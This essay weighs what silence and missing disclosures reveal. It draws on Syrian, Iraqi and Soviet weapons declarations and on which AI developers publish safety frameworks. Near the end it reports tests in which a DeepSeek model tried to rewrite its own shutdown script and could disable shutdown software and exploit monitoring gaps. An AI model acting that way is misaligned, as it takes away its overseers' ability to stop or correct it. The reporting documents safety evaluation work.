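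The Soviet Union's yearly reports, which began in 1987, did not mention the weapons work. Other governments learned much more about the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who headed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed, and Russia acknowledged it on a new form for past activities. British and American officials considered even that account incomplete.

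In this system, the most dangerous member filed its forms and many harmless members did not. The invented figures below show how that can happen. The last column is the Bayes factor in favour of a forbidden programme.

| | Chance of filing with no forbidden programme | Chance of filing with a forbidden programme | Bayes factor from a missing report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small state, no inspectors | 40% | 90% | 0.17 |
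| Small state, inspectors | 40% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Large state, no inspectors | 95% | 90% | 2 |
| Large state, inspectors | 95% | 50% | 10 |

A state with a secret programme has every reason to keep its paperwork in order, so without inspectors it files a report almost every year. A missing report from a small state should then make an observer less suspicious. Inspectors make it dangerous to file a false report, but a missing one is still weak evidence of a secret programme if the state might simply lack the staff to reply. It is strong evidence only when the state can clearly answer and someone will check what it writes.

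Members could move small states closer to that row by helping them with the forms. At meetings in 2012 and 2013, they discussed how to get more states to take part, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) still lists confidence-building and transparency on the agenda for August 2026. With more help available, fewer states could blame a missing report on a lack of staff, but that help would not have exposed the Soviet programme.

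### Syria's incomplete list

Syria gave inspectors a declaration of its chemical weapons. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013, Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and agreed to declare and give up its stocks. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Syria joined under pressure from Russia and the United States, and that joining averted threatened airstrikes.

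President Bashar al-Assad's government could hardly have stayed silent in those circumstances. It listed 26 locations, and ships carried the declared chemicals out of the country for destruction. When the penalty for silence is severe, a government will probably submit a declaration, but it can still leave out weapons it wants to keep. Outsiders then have to look for omissions in the declaration, which are harder to see than a missing declaration.

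From 2014, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could not confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate or complete, and Syria amended it repeatedly as they asked questions. The OPCW's governing council adopted a decision on the declaration in March 2016, and a monthly report by OPCW (2026) still cited that decision.

Evidence also came from outside the paperwork. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, nearly three years after Syria had supposedly handed over everything it needed to make the gas. UN and OPCW investigators held Assad's government responsible, which Syria denied. If the investigators were right, Syria had either kept some of its old stock or made more.

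Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 they began visiting undeclared sites they considered high priority, and at several of them they found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the OPCW has reason to believe there are about 100 sites beyond the 26 that Syria declared. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) lists more than 70 rockets and bombs among the finds, along with ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

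Fadel Abdulghany, who runs a Syrian human rights group, calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The finds prove that it was false, and an army is unlikely to have lost track of dozens of chemical weapons at several sites, along with the ingredients for more. But the finds don't by themselves prove who decided to falsify the declaration. The documents may show that, as well as how many of the 100 suspected sites ever held anything. A suspected site can turn out to be harmless, as one did in North Korea.

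The inspectors had been right to withhold their approval for twelve years, but they could not prove what was missing while Assad controlled the sites. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in June that the new government had cooperated closely, giving access to sites and supplying documents, according to UN Geneva (2026). Assad's government had the same treaty duties and could have provided that access and those documents at any time since 2013.

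## When states keep others uncertain on purpose

Assad's government wanted other states to believe that its list of chemical weapons was complete. That was ordinary secrecy, which works best when nobody suspects there is anything to find. A state that practises strategic opacity instead wants others to be aware that they don't know what it has, because their doubt protects it. A flat denial therefore usually points to secrecy or honesty, while a refusal to confirm or deny points to opacity.

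### Why armed and unarmed states might both refuse inspectors

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power that has advanced weapons and a small power that may try to build them. The small power first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to allow inspections, which are cheap and always accurate. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

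Each leader has private information. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never wants to attack; a hawk, who would attack even an armed state; or an opportunist, who would attack only an unarmed one. The small power's leader knows whether the country is armed and may be "normal" or "crazy", meaning likely to do something like share the weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons, but they cannot tell whether the leader who controls them is normal or crazy.

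This example of the model uses invented numbers. The big power's leader has a 30% chance of being a dove, a 60% chance of being an opportunist and a 10% chance of being a hawk. An opportunist would gain between 0 and 1 from an attack, with every value equally likely. The small power's leader has a 10% chance of being crazy. The big power loses 5 if it attacks an armed state, 1 if it leaves weapons with a normal leader and 6 if it leaves them with a crazy one. The small power gives up 1.48 to run a weapons programme, which works half the time and cuts the harm it would suffer in an attack from 10 to 2.

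If armed states always admit inspectors, a state that refuses must be unarmed, and everyone except the doves attacks it. Weapons reduce the risk of attack from 70% to 10%, so every small power tries to get them.

If nobody admits inspectors, the big power has to guess which small powers are armed. In the stable outcome, crazy leaders of small powers always start a programme and normal ones start one a third of the time, so 20% of small powers are armed. The big power then loses 1 on average if it attacks and 0.45 if it holds back. Attacking therefore makes sense only if its leader would gain more than 0.55 from doing so, which is true of all the hawks and the keener opportunists.

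| | Armed states admit inspectors | Nobody admits inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal leaders who start a programme | 100% | 33% |
| Small powers that are armed | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of an attack | 40% | 37% |

Small powers, armed or unarmed, do not want to reveal whether they have weapons. An unarmed state that admitted inspectors would raise its risk of attack from 37% to 70%. An armed state that disclosed its weapons would face the same 70% risk, because the big power would suspect that its leader was crazy. That suspicion is reasonable, since crazy leaders value keeping their weapons more and so have more to gain from a disclosure that might prevent an attack.

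This is why unraveling fails here, even though inspectors can verify everything about the weapons. A refusal doesn't suggest that the state is hiding weapons under either convention. When every small power refuses, a refusal has a Bayes factor of 1, so the big power should still think there is a 20% chance of weapons. Under the other convention, a refusal proves that the state has none.

In this example, every type of big-power leader prefers silence, because fewer small powers then arm. When weapons are cheaper to develop, some opportunists prefer inspections, so that they can attack if there are no weapons. Baliga and Sjöström find a third outcome, in which these opportunists demand inspections and the demand leads the small power to arm. Hawks send the same conciliatory message as doves, because they intend to attack anyway and prefer an unarmed target.

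### Secrets kept in the same place

Baliga and Sjöström's small power wants to hide whether it has weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a state might refuse inspectors even if it would be happy for everyone to know whether it is armed. Inspections have to be intrusive enough to catch cheating, but the inspectors may also learn where the state is vulnerable. If even the least intrusive inspection that would catch cheating reveals too much, no agreement can satisfy both sides.

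Between the world wars, the British Admiralty feared that inspectors checking arms limits would discover how low its stocks had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Battleships were easier to limit because spies could see them under construction, so the treaties needed no inspectors.

The seriousness of the problem depends on what else the inspectors would see. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two governments later agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. A state that refuses such a limited check has a weaker excuse than one that refuses to open all its bases.

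### Iraq's missing records

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Sanctions would stay in place until it did. Reid Pauly, in *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), describes how Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, ordered officials to destroy the weapons secretly and to declare only what the UN already knew about. They also destroyed most of the records that could have proved the destruction.

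In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, who had helped run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraqi officials packed boxes of hidden documents into a henhouse on his farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The CIA later judged that this was a genuine attempt to disclose the programmes. But at the time, the documents revealed more work on biological weapons than the UN had suspected, so outsiders became more convinced that Iraq was good at hiding things.

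Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in late 2002. On 7 December 2002 Iraq gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which still did not account for many of its old weapons. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, called the omissions another material breach of Iraq's obligations. In February 2003 Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectors, warned the Security Council not to assume that the missing chemical agents existed, though he could not rule out that they did.

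In 2002, American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of current Iraqi weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman report that the agencies' conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq's skill at concealment seemed to explain why they had found so little. Team B had reasoned similarly about Soviet submarine detection.

Ambiguous evidence then seemed to confirm the presumption. Powell told the UN about intercepted messages in which Iraqi officials ordered a site cleaned before inspectors arrived. According to *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023), Iraqi records later showed that the officials were worried about residue from a programme that had ended long before.

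The analysts erred mainly in judging how a disarmed Iraq would behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst was at first 60% confident that Iraq had weapons and thought an armed Iraq would leave gaps in its declaration 95% of the time. If the analyst expected a disarmed Iraq to leave such gaps only 20% of the time, seeing them should have raised that confidence to 88%. But a disarmed Iraq that had burned its records might leave gaps 80% of the time, which would justify only 64% confidence.

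After the invasion in March 2003, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. The team had about 1,600 people, including Britons and Australians. Duelfer, who led the group from January 2004, recounts in *Finding the Truth* that it found no stockpiles but did find some activities and materials that Iraq should have declared.

The group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) concluded that Iraq's weapons capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991" and that Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended, although Iraq had no written plan for doing so. Outsiders were right to distrust his intentions, but this did not mean that he had weapons.

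### Did Saddam want the doubt?

Duelfer thought that Saddam had been ambiguous on purpose. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that he told the Senate the main aim was to deter Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons. Baliga and Sjöström cite a study of the regime which found that Saddam told his inner circle there were no weapons but refused to remove all doubt because he feared that doing so would encourage an attack.

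Saddam Hussein had a plausible reason to keep others uncertain about Iraq's military strength. He feared Iran's army and was also under threat from the United States. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a situation like this, in which one enemy would attack if the country looked weak and another would attack if it seemed to be growing strong. Under some conditions, ambiguity is the country's best response to both.

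A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva similarly argued that Saddam hadn't tried to prove a negative and had deliberately obscured what he was doing. The writer was replying to other scholars, who had argued that Saddam could not prove one.

Historians who have used the regime's captured records mostly disagree that Iraq kept others uncertain about its weapons on purpose. Helfont points out that Iraq had denied having the weapons for a decade, which does not fit with trying to make enemies think it might have them. The Iraqi general who coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt" later withdrew the claim and said that Western news reports had influenced him. In a private meeting in 1998, Saddam told colleagues who might have suspected otherwise, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

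*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains Iraq's behaviour differently. Both further admissions and continued denial made it less likely that the UN would lift sanctions. Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials. In August 1995 he ordered them to cooperate fully, but they went on acting as if they had something to hide.

Pauly accepts much of this but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In his account, Iraqi leaders stopped cooperating because they concluded that America would punish them whatever they did. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Pauly admits that his theory doesn't explain why Saddam let inspectors return in 2002.

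Coe and Vaynman emphasise Saddam's personal safety in explaining why Iraq obstructed inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the Special Security Organization, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him from coups. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while it was trying to overthrow him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Pauly finds the best evidence for this explanation in the later 1990s, especially after 1998, so it may not account for the earlier concealment.

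The case against deliberate ambiguity is itself partly an argument from silence, because it relies on the fact that no such plan appears in millions of pages of records. PBS (2004) reported Duelfer's view that the regime had carefully avoided keeping written records, and Saddam could have kept a bluff to himself. But he recorded many frank discussions with his advisers about weapons and sanctions, and a bluff lasting years would probably have left some trace in those recordings.

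The main evidence for a bluff comes from prisoners. The Iraq Survey Group warned that detainees feared prosecution and tried to shift blame, and Duelfer thought Saddam talked partly to shape his legacy. The records are better evidence, and they suggest that Iraq failed to prove it had disarmed mostly because of fear, disorder and its own earlier lies. They don't rule out that Saddam saw some benefit in Iran's uncertainty.

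### Israel's open secret

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, but almost everyone believes it does. Much of the evidence came from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear site, whose photographs and account appeared in a British newspaper in 1986. Observers therefore don't need to infer anything from the government's silence.

The blog post *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), about a seminar at Columbia University, calls Israel the most puzzling case, since deterrence would seem to require a state to show its strength. Baliga and Sjöström quote a journalist who explains that ambiguity lets Israel deter attacks without an open declaration that could bring sanctions or start a regional arms race.

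The model fits Israel only loosely, because there is little doubt that Israel has nuclear weapons. Its policy of not confirming them mainly spares other governments from having to respond to an official admission. The policy also leaves them uncertain about how many weapons Israel has and when it would use them.

### Countries that stopped publishing warhead numbers

A state that acknowledges having nuclear weapons can still keep others uncertain about how many it has. In 2010 Britain announced that it had no more than 225 warheads and planned to reduce the limit to 180. In March 2021 it raised the limit to 260 and stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile and its deployed warheads and missiles. The government called this deliberate ambiguity, intended to complicate a potential attacker's calculations.

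The United States has changed its policy on disclosing the size of its nuclear stockpile several times. It published the total for the first time in decades in 2010, declined to release the 2018 figure when researchers asked for it, and resumed publication in October 2021. The newly released figures showed 3,822 warheads in 2017, 3,785 in 2018 and 3,805 in 2019, so the undisclosed changes were small. In July 2024 it published the total for September 2023, which was 3,748.

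China has never published how many nuclear warheads it has. Its officials argue that a country with a smaller arsenal can't be as open about numbers, and that its promise never to use nuclear weapons first matters more. Japan made a similar argument about its smaller navy in 1938. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile to be in the low 200s in 2020 and in the low 600s for 2024. If those estimates are right, China greatly enlarged its stockpile while keeping the size secret, whereas the United States hardly enlarged its own during its period of secrecy.

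Russia and the United States also used to exchange figures under New START, the treaty limiting their deployed long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Could an AI developer benefit from opacity?

A wish to keep others uncertain is a plausible explanation for silence if an adversary would act on the answer, doubt would make that adversary more cautious, and the silent party would suffer from looking weak. Iraq in 2002 had adversaries who would act on the answer and good reason to fear looking weak, but American doubt about its weapons led to an invasion rather than caution.

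AI developers may have adversaries of this sort. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the possibility that foreign governments would attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power through AI. A company's independence might not reassure those governments. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

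These governments, however, would mostly want to know what a company's models can do and how the United States might use them. A general safety policy reveals little about either. Uncertainty about whether a developer tests its models also wouldn't make an attack more dangerous for the attacker, which is how doubt deters an attack in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

That model also depends on armed states staying silent, so that unarmed states can hide among them. Armed states stay silent because disclosure would make their leaders look crazy. Publishing a safety policy wouldn't make a careful AI developer look reckless, so it can publish one to distinguish itself from careless developers. The main exception, as with commercial rivals, is a policy that reveals that an AI model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

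Doubt about a rival's AI could even lead to a preventive attack. Patell and Guest suggest the United States might reduce that risk by reassuring its adversaries, partly through public commitments. They doubt promises alone would be enough, because a country might break them once it became much more powerful. Still, their argument gives a developer worried about foreign governments a reason to publish its limits.

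Coe and Vaynman's argument is a better excuse for secrecy, but it applies more to inspections than to policies. An outsider who checked a developer's safeguards in person might also learn how to steal its models. Coe and Vaynman expect this kind of problem to be milder at civilian sites that hold few other secrets. They also suggest that a third party trusted by both sides could monitor a state and report only whether it was keeping its agreement. Similarly, a trusted tester could confirm that a developer follows its published policy without revealing how the developer's security works.

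## Which AI developers publish safety policies and which do not

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published a frontier safety framework. METR listed them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that did not count as frameworks for severe risks.

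### The count since 2023

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit in May 2024. Naver and Magic followed that summer. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, as the deadline set in Seoul arrived, though xAI's was only a draft.

The list of AI developers with published safety policies had reached twelve by March 2025 and had not grown by December. The deadline for publishing seems to have prompted half of the twelve, but none of the companies that missed it published a policy in the next nine months. This made it much harder for an observer to believe in December than in March that a missing policy was merely late.

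The Future of Life Institute also counted safety frameworks for its July 2026 index, which covers nine leading developers and uses evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had none. Z.ai and Mistral had promised to publish one by signing the Seoul commitments, which Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed.

DeepSeek left the second group on 3 December 2026, when it posted a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Some others in that group may also have published policies since those counts.

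### Country, size and other patterns

American companies were much likelier than others to keep the Seoul promise.

| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework by December 2025 | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection |
| China | 3 | 0 | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 (Naver) | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 (G42) | Technology Innovation Institute |
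| Canada | 1 | 1 (Cohere) | |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral |

Nine of the eleven American signatories published safety policies, compared with three of the other nine. But signatories from the same place also differ. G42 published a policy while the Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, did not, and in South Korea Naver published one but Samsung did not. Some Chinese developers now publish too. Besides DeepSeek, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a general framework for managing frontier risks, jointly with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation.

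No American law required a framework when these nine companies published theirs, so national law does not explain the American lead. Mistral, by contrast, is based in the European Union, where rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Legal deadlines have had a clearer effect on what the published documents contain. The Future of Life Institute observed that all five companies with frameworks had published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic, for example, now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it updated in March 2026. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage, closely matching the thresholds in California, New York and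 Illinois law.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All six published frameworks, though membership may not have caused this, since the forum was meant for companies already committed to safety work. Six of the other fourteen signatories also published frameworks, so being outside the forum is only weak evidence that a company did not publish one.

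The companies with the most capable models publish safety frameworks, but among other developers, publication does not track model capability. Naver, Cohere and Magic published frameworks without having leading models, while Z.ai and Alibaba had models capable enough to be included in the index but published no framework. Two of the six signatories without a published framework can reasonably cite their distance from the frontier. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, and 01.AI's founder said in early 2025 that the company would stop training the largest models.

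A company's size explains even less about whether it publishes a safety policy. Magic is a small start-up, and Alibaba is one of the world's largest technology companies. Mistral trails its American rivals in adoption and revenue, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026), but it is much bigger than Magic.

A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download might find a framework harder to write. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article in the Chinese business press, that the developer then has less control over how people use the model, and that the filters on its own servers do not apply to downloaded copies. All four companies without a framework in June 2026 release open weights. Mistral did so with its Medium 3.5 model that spring, according to ConductAtlas. But Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia have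 frameworks and have also released open-weight models. Alibaba can no longer give this reason for its strongest model, Qwen4-Max, because it kept the weights closed in November 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

The strongest of these patterns combines a company's nationality with whether it made a dated public promise. None of the patterns is reliable enough for an observer to infer why a particular company has not published a policy.

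### Companies that did safety work without a policy

On 20 April 2026, the Future of Life Institute emailed the nine companies in its index a survey about safety practices they might not have made public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered every earlier survey.

So of the companies without a framework, only Z.ai answered. The previous year's survey, from the Future of Life Institute (2025), had an option for such companies, "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". Like the "nothing to declare" box on the biological weapons forms, this option lets an outsider distinguish a company that admits it has not published a framework from one that ignored the question.

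Reviewers for the 2026 index found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. They credited it with a dedicated safety team, some ability to respond to incidents and some protection against threats from models used inside the company. But it still got an F for risk assessment, the part of the index that covers tests for dangerous capabilities. The survey gave Z.ai a chance to describe such tests in reply to direct questions, so the lack of evidence for them is more significant than it would be if no one had asked.

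Alibaba did not answer, but the reviewers found safety work there too, with one team working on its Qwen models and another on security across the company. Alibaba had also disclosed more than its peers about how prone its models were to misaligned behaviour.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up not on METR's list, said in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking abilities of its new Kimi K3.1 Pro model, whose weights it planned to release (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). A false claim of this sort would be risky, because outsiders can download an open-weight model and try to make it hack.

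In September 2025, DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* on its R1 model, released that January, and included safety evaluations. They mostly measured how readily the model would produce harmful material, including when users tried to trick it. DeepSeek acknowledged that such tricks could get dangerous content out of the model and that other people could weaken its safeguards by training it further. A company can do all this testing without finding out how much its model would help someone seriously trying to build a weapon.

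That same month, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks as well. According to Digitimes, the report relied on unnamed sources and gave no details of the evaluation's scope or timing, and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. This is weak evidence, since a source friendly to the company might have exaggerated. But it fits the *Nature* paper, which shows that DeepSeek had people able to run safety tests and willing to report some of the results. An observer at the end of 2025 should have thought it likely that DeepSeek tested for ordinary harms, and perhaps as likely as not that it tested for severe ones.

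DeepSeek also showed signs of improvement before it published a policy. In October 2026, a Chinese safety group found that the company's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones, although it could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026).

### What DeepSeek published in December 2026

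DeepSeek's policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. For each of them, the company places an unreleased model in one of three tiers. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes how they work:

- An L1 model is less capable in the relevant area than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may release its weights once it passes a safety assessment.
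- An L2 model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. It needs further analysis and safeguards, and a new ethics committee has to approve the release of its weights.
- An L3 model matches or beats the leading closed models. The committee may approve an open release only if an assessment shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's red lines, and the company must keep written records of the decision.

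The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, product and other teams, and it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires separate approval to offer a model on its own website and to release the weights, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the provider's filters. Shortly before the policy appeared, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% of the time with them off, ChinaTechNews reports. DeepSeek now tests models intended for open release without the filters, according to 刘.

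The document has the main parts of a frontier safety framework: capability tiers, tests, safeguards and a named body that decides. One weakness is that the tiers depend on what other companies have released. A model that would be L2 today could be L1 next year without becoming any less dangerous, if a rival releases a stronger open-weight model. Withholding a weaker model does gain little once a stronger one is freely available, but if several developers reason this way, each release makes the next one easier to approve.

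The committee was new, so an observer in June would probably have been right to infer from DeepSeek's silence that nobody there had this formal authority over open releases. But DeepSeek had done safety testing, as the *Nature* paper had already shown. The summary does not make clear when DeepSeek began testing for severe risks, and the company has not published the full internal policy.

### Answering to the regulator

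One defence of Chinese companies that publish no safety policy is that they show their safety work to the government instead of the public. Before launching a public service, a provider may have to file its algorithms with regulators and complete a security assessment. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, explains how to do this. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but regulators use it to judge whether they have obeyed the binding rules. Penalties for breaking those rules include suspension of the service and fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover.

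Chinese companies also have less to gain from publishing. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, told reporters that American developers publish risk reports partly to help them raise money. Digitimes attributes Chinese companies' discretion to a fear of damaging market confidence. According to CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at a value of $7 billion. It did so without a published framework, which fits this account.

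If this defence is right, a careful Chinese company would seldom publish, and its silence would be weak evidence, just as a secretive military's is. The defence is strong for the risks that Chinese regulators ask about but much weaker for those that frontier safety frameworks cover. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addressed frontier risks, so a company could fully satisfy the regulator without testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

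China's leading AI standards body released a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read it as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open models and about loss of control. But the framework only indicates where the rules are heading, so companies that wait for the rules have not yet had to act.

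The index's reviewers object to this waiting. One called leaving such matters entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". They also gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek little credit for signing Chinese industry commitments that include a promise to assess misuse in "frontier fields", which one reviewer called "generic".

The reviewers have the stronger argument on frontier risks, because complying with rules about other matters doesn't replace testing. Still, criticizing a company's strategy as passive doesn't show that the company runs no tests of its own. DeepSeek's policy covers loss of control and biological weapons, which no Chinese law required, so at least one of the three companies had stopped waiting for regulation by December.

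### Mistral

Mistral cannot use the Chinese companies' defence. It signed the Seoul commitments, missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework and still had none sixteen months later, when the index's reviewers gave it the lowest overall score of the nine companies. Mistral's *Do you have a Code of Conduct?* page describes a code that sets ethical and legal standards for the company and its suppliers, but it does not mention dangerous capabilities.

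Mistral may have a safety framework that it hasn't published. Under the European code of practice, a company gives its framework to the EU's AI Office and does not have to publish it in full. If Mistral has a private framework, the absence of a public one would not mean that its safety practices had failed.

Mistral's own statements make a less charitable explanation more likely. According to the Future of Life Institute, its leaders have consistently played down, and at times dismissed, the risks that a safety framework would address. People who think a risk is imaginary have little reason to spend money testing for it. Mistral's leaders might sincerely reply that their models are too weak to be dangerous, but that is becoming harder to defend. In May 2026, Mistral was developing a model for banks that could not get access to Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments.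 According to The Star, it was unclear how Mistral's model would compare.

Mistral's silence is therefore fairly strong evidence that it did little testing for severe risks up to mid-2026, mostly because the company broke a promise and its leaders doubt that the work is needed.

### Safe Superintelligence and developers with no product

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The founders said the company would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing before it was finished. The company was not among the publishers or the other signatories on METR's December 2025 list.

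The company had no product on sale, so it had no launch to report in a system card, no customers asking for assurances, and no model that outsiders could test. Much of a typical safety framework would not apply to it either, because the best-developed sections cover public releases. But some of the dangers that frameworks address arise before release. Thieves could steal the weights of an unreleased model, and staff could lose control of one they use for research. A policy on these dangers would be worth having, and the company could publish the policy's main limits without revealing its research.

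Finding no published safety policy may be only weak evidence that a company is careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small, careful research company has a 60% chance of writing down its safety practice and, if it does, a 40% chance of publishing it. Suppose also that a careless company has a 10% chance of publishing something, and that an observer would find a published policy 98% of the time. The Bayes factor for finding nothing is then about 1.2, so a 20% suspicion that the company is careless should rise only to about 23%. The company's name and stated purpose should not reassure the observer much, because a careless company could have chosen the same ones.

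### How much a published framework reveals

Some published frameworks promise little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company with no framework would score zero, and Cohere's score is closer to that than to the median.

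The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop these practices, compared with decades for airlines. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Many also used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" when describing major decisions like halting development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may currently do more to help companies work out their own practices than to help outsiders hold them to account.

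The Future of Life Institute's index also includes companies with no framework, so they can be compared with companies that have one. The table shows the situation in June 2026, before DeepSeek published its framework. The highest possible overall score is 4.3.

| | Framework | Answered survey | Grade for safety framework | Grade for risk assessment | Grade for current harms | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
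| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ | D− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | D− | F | C− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | F | C− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | No | D | D− | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | No | F | F | F | 0.33 |

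The five companies with published frameworks have an average overall score of 1.78, compared with 0.64 for the four without. Most of that gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other two companies with frameworks average 0.99, and two of the four companies without frameworks scored higher than xAI.

Even on the quality of safety frameworks, xAI's published framework got only a D, while Z.ai and Alibaba got a D− without having one. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for their safety teams and the commitments they had signed. They marked xAI down because its framework did not tie crossing a threshold to any decision about release, and because they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI shows that a company can publish a framework without showing much sign of following it.

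These grades can't show how well publication predicts practice, because the reviewers worked mostly from public documents and had little to grade when a company was silent. The grades for current harms are less affected, since they draw on outside tests of the models and on reported incidents. Two of the five companies that got at least a C− for current harms had no framework (40%), as did two of the four that got lower grades (50%). On these figures, the lack of a framework has a Bayes factor of only 1.25 in favour of poor performance, which would raise a 20% suspicion of poor performance to 24%.

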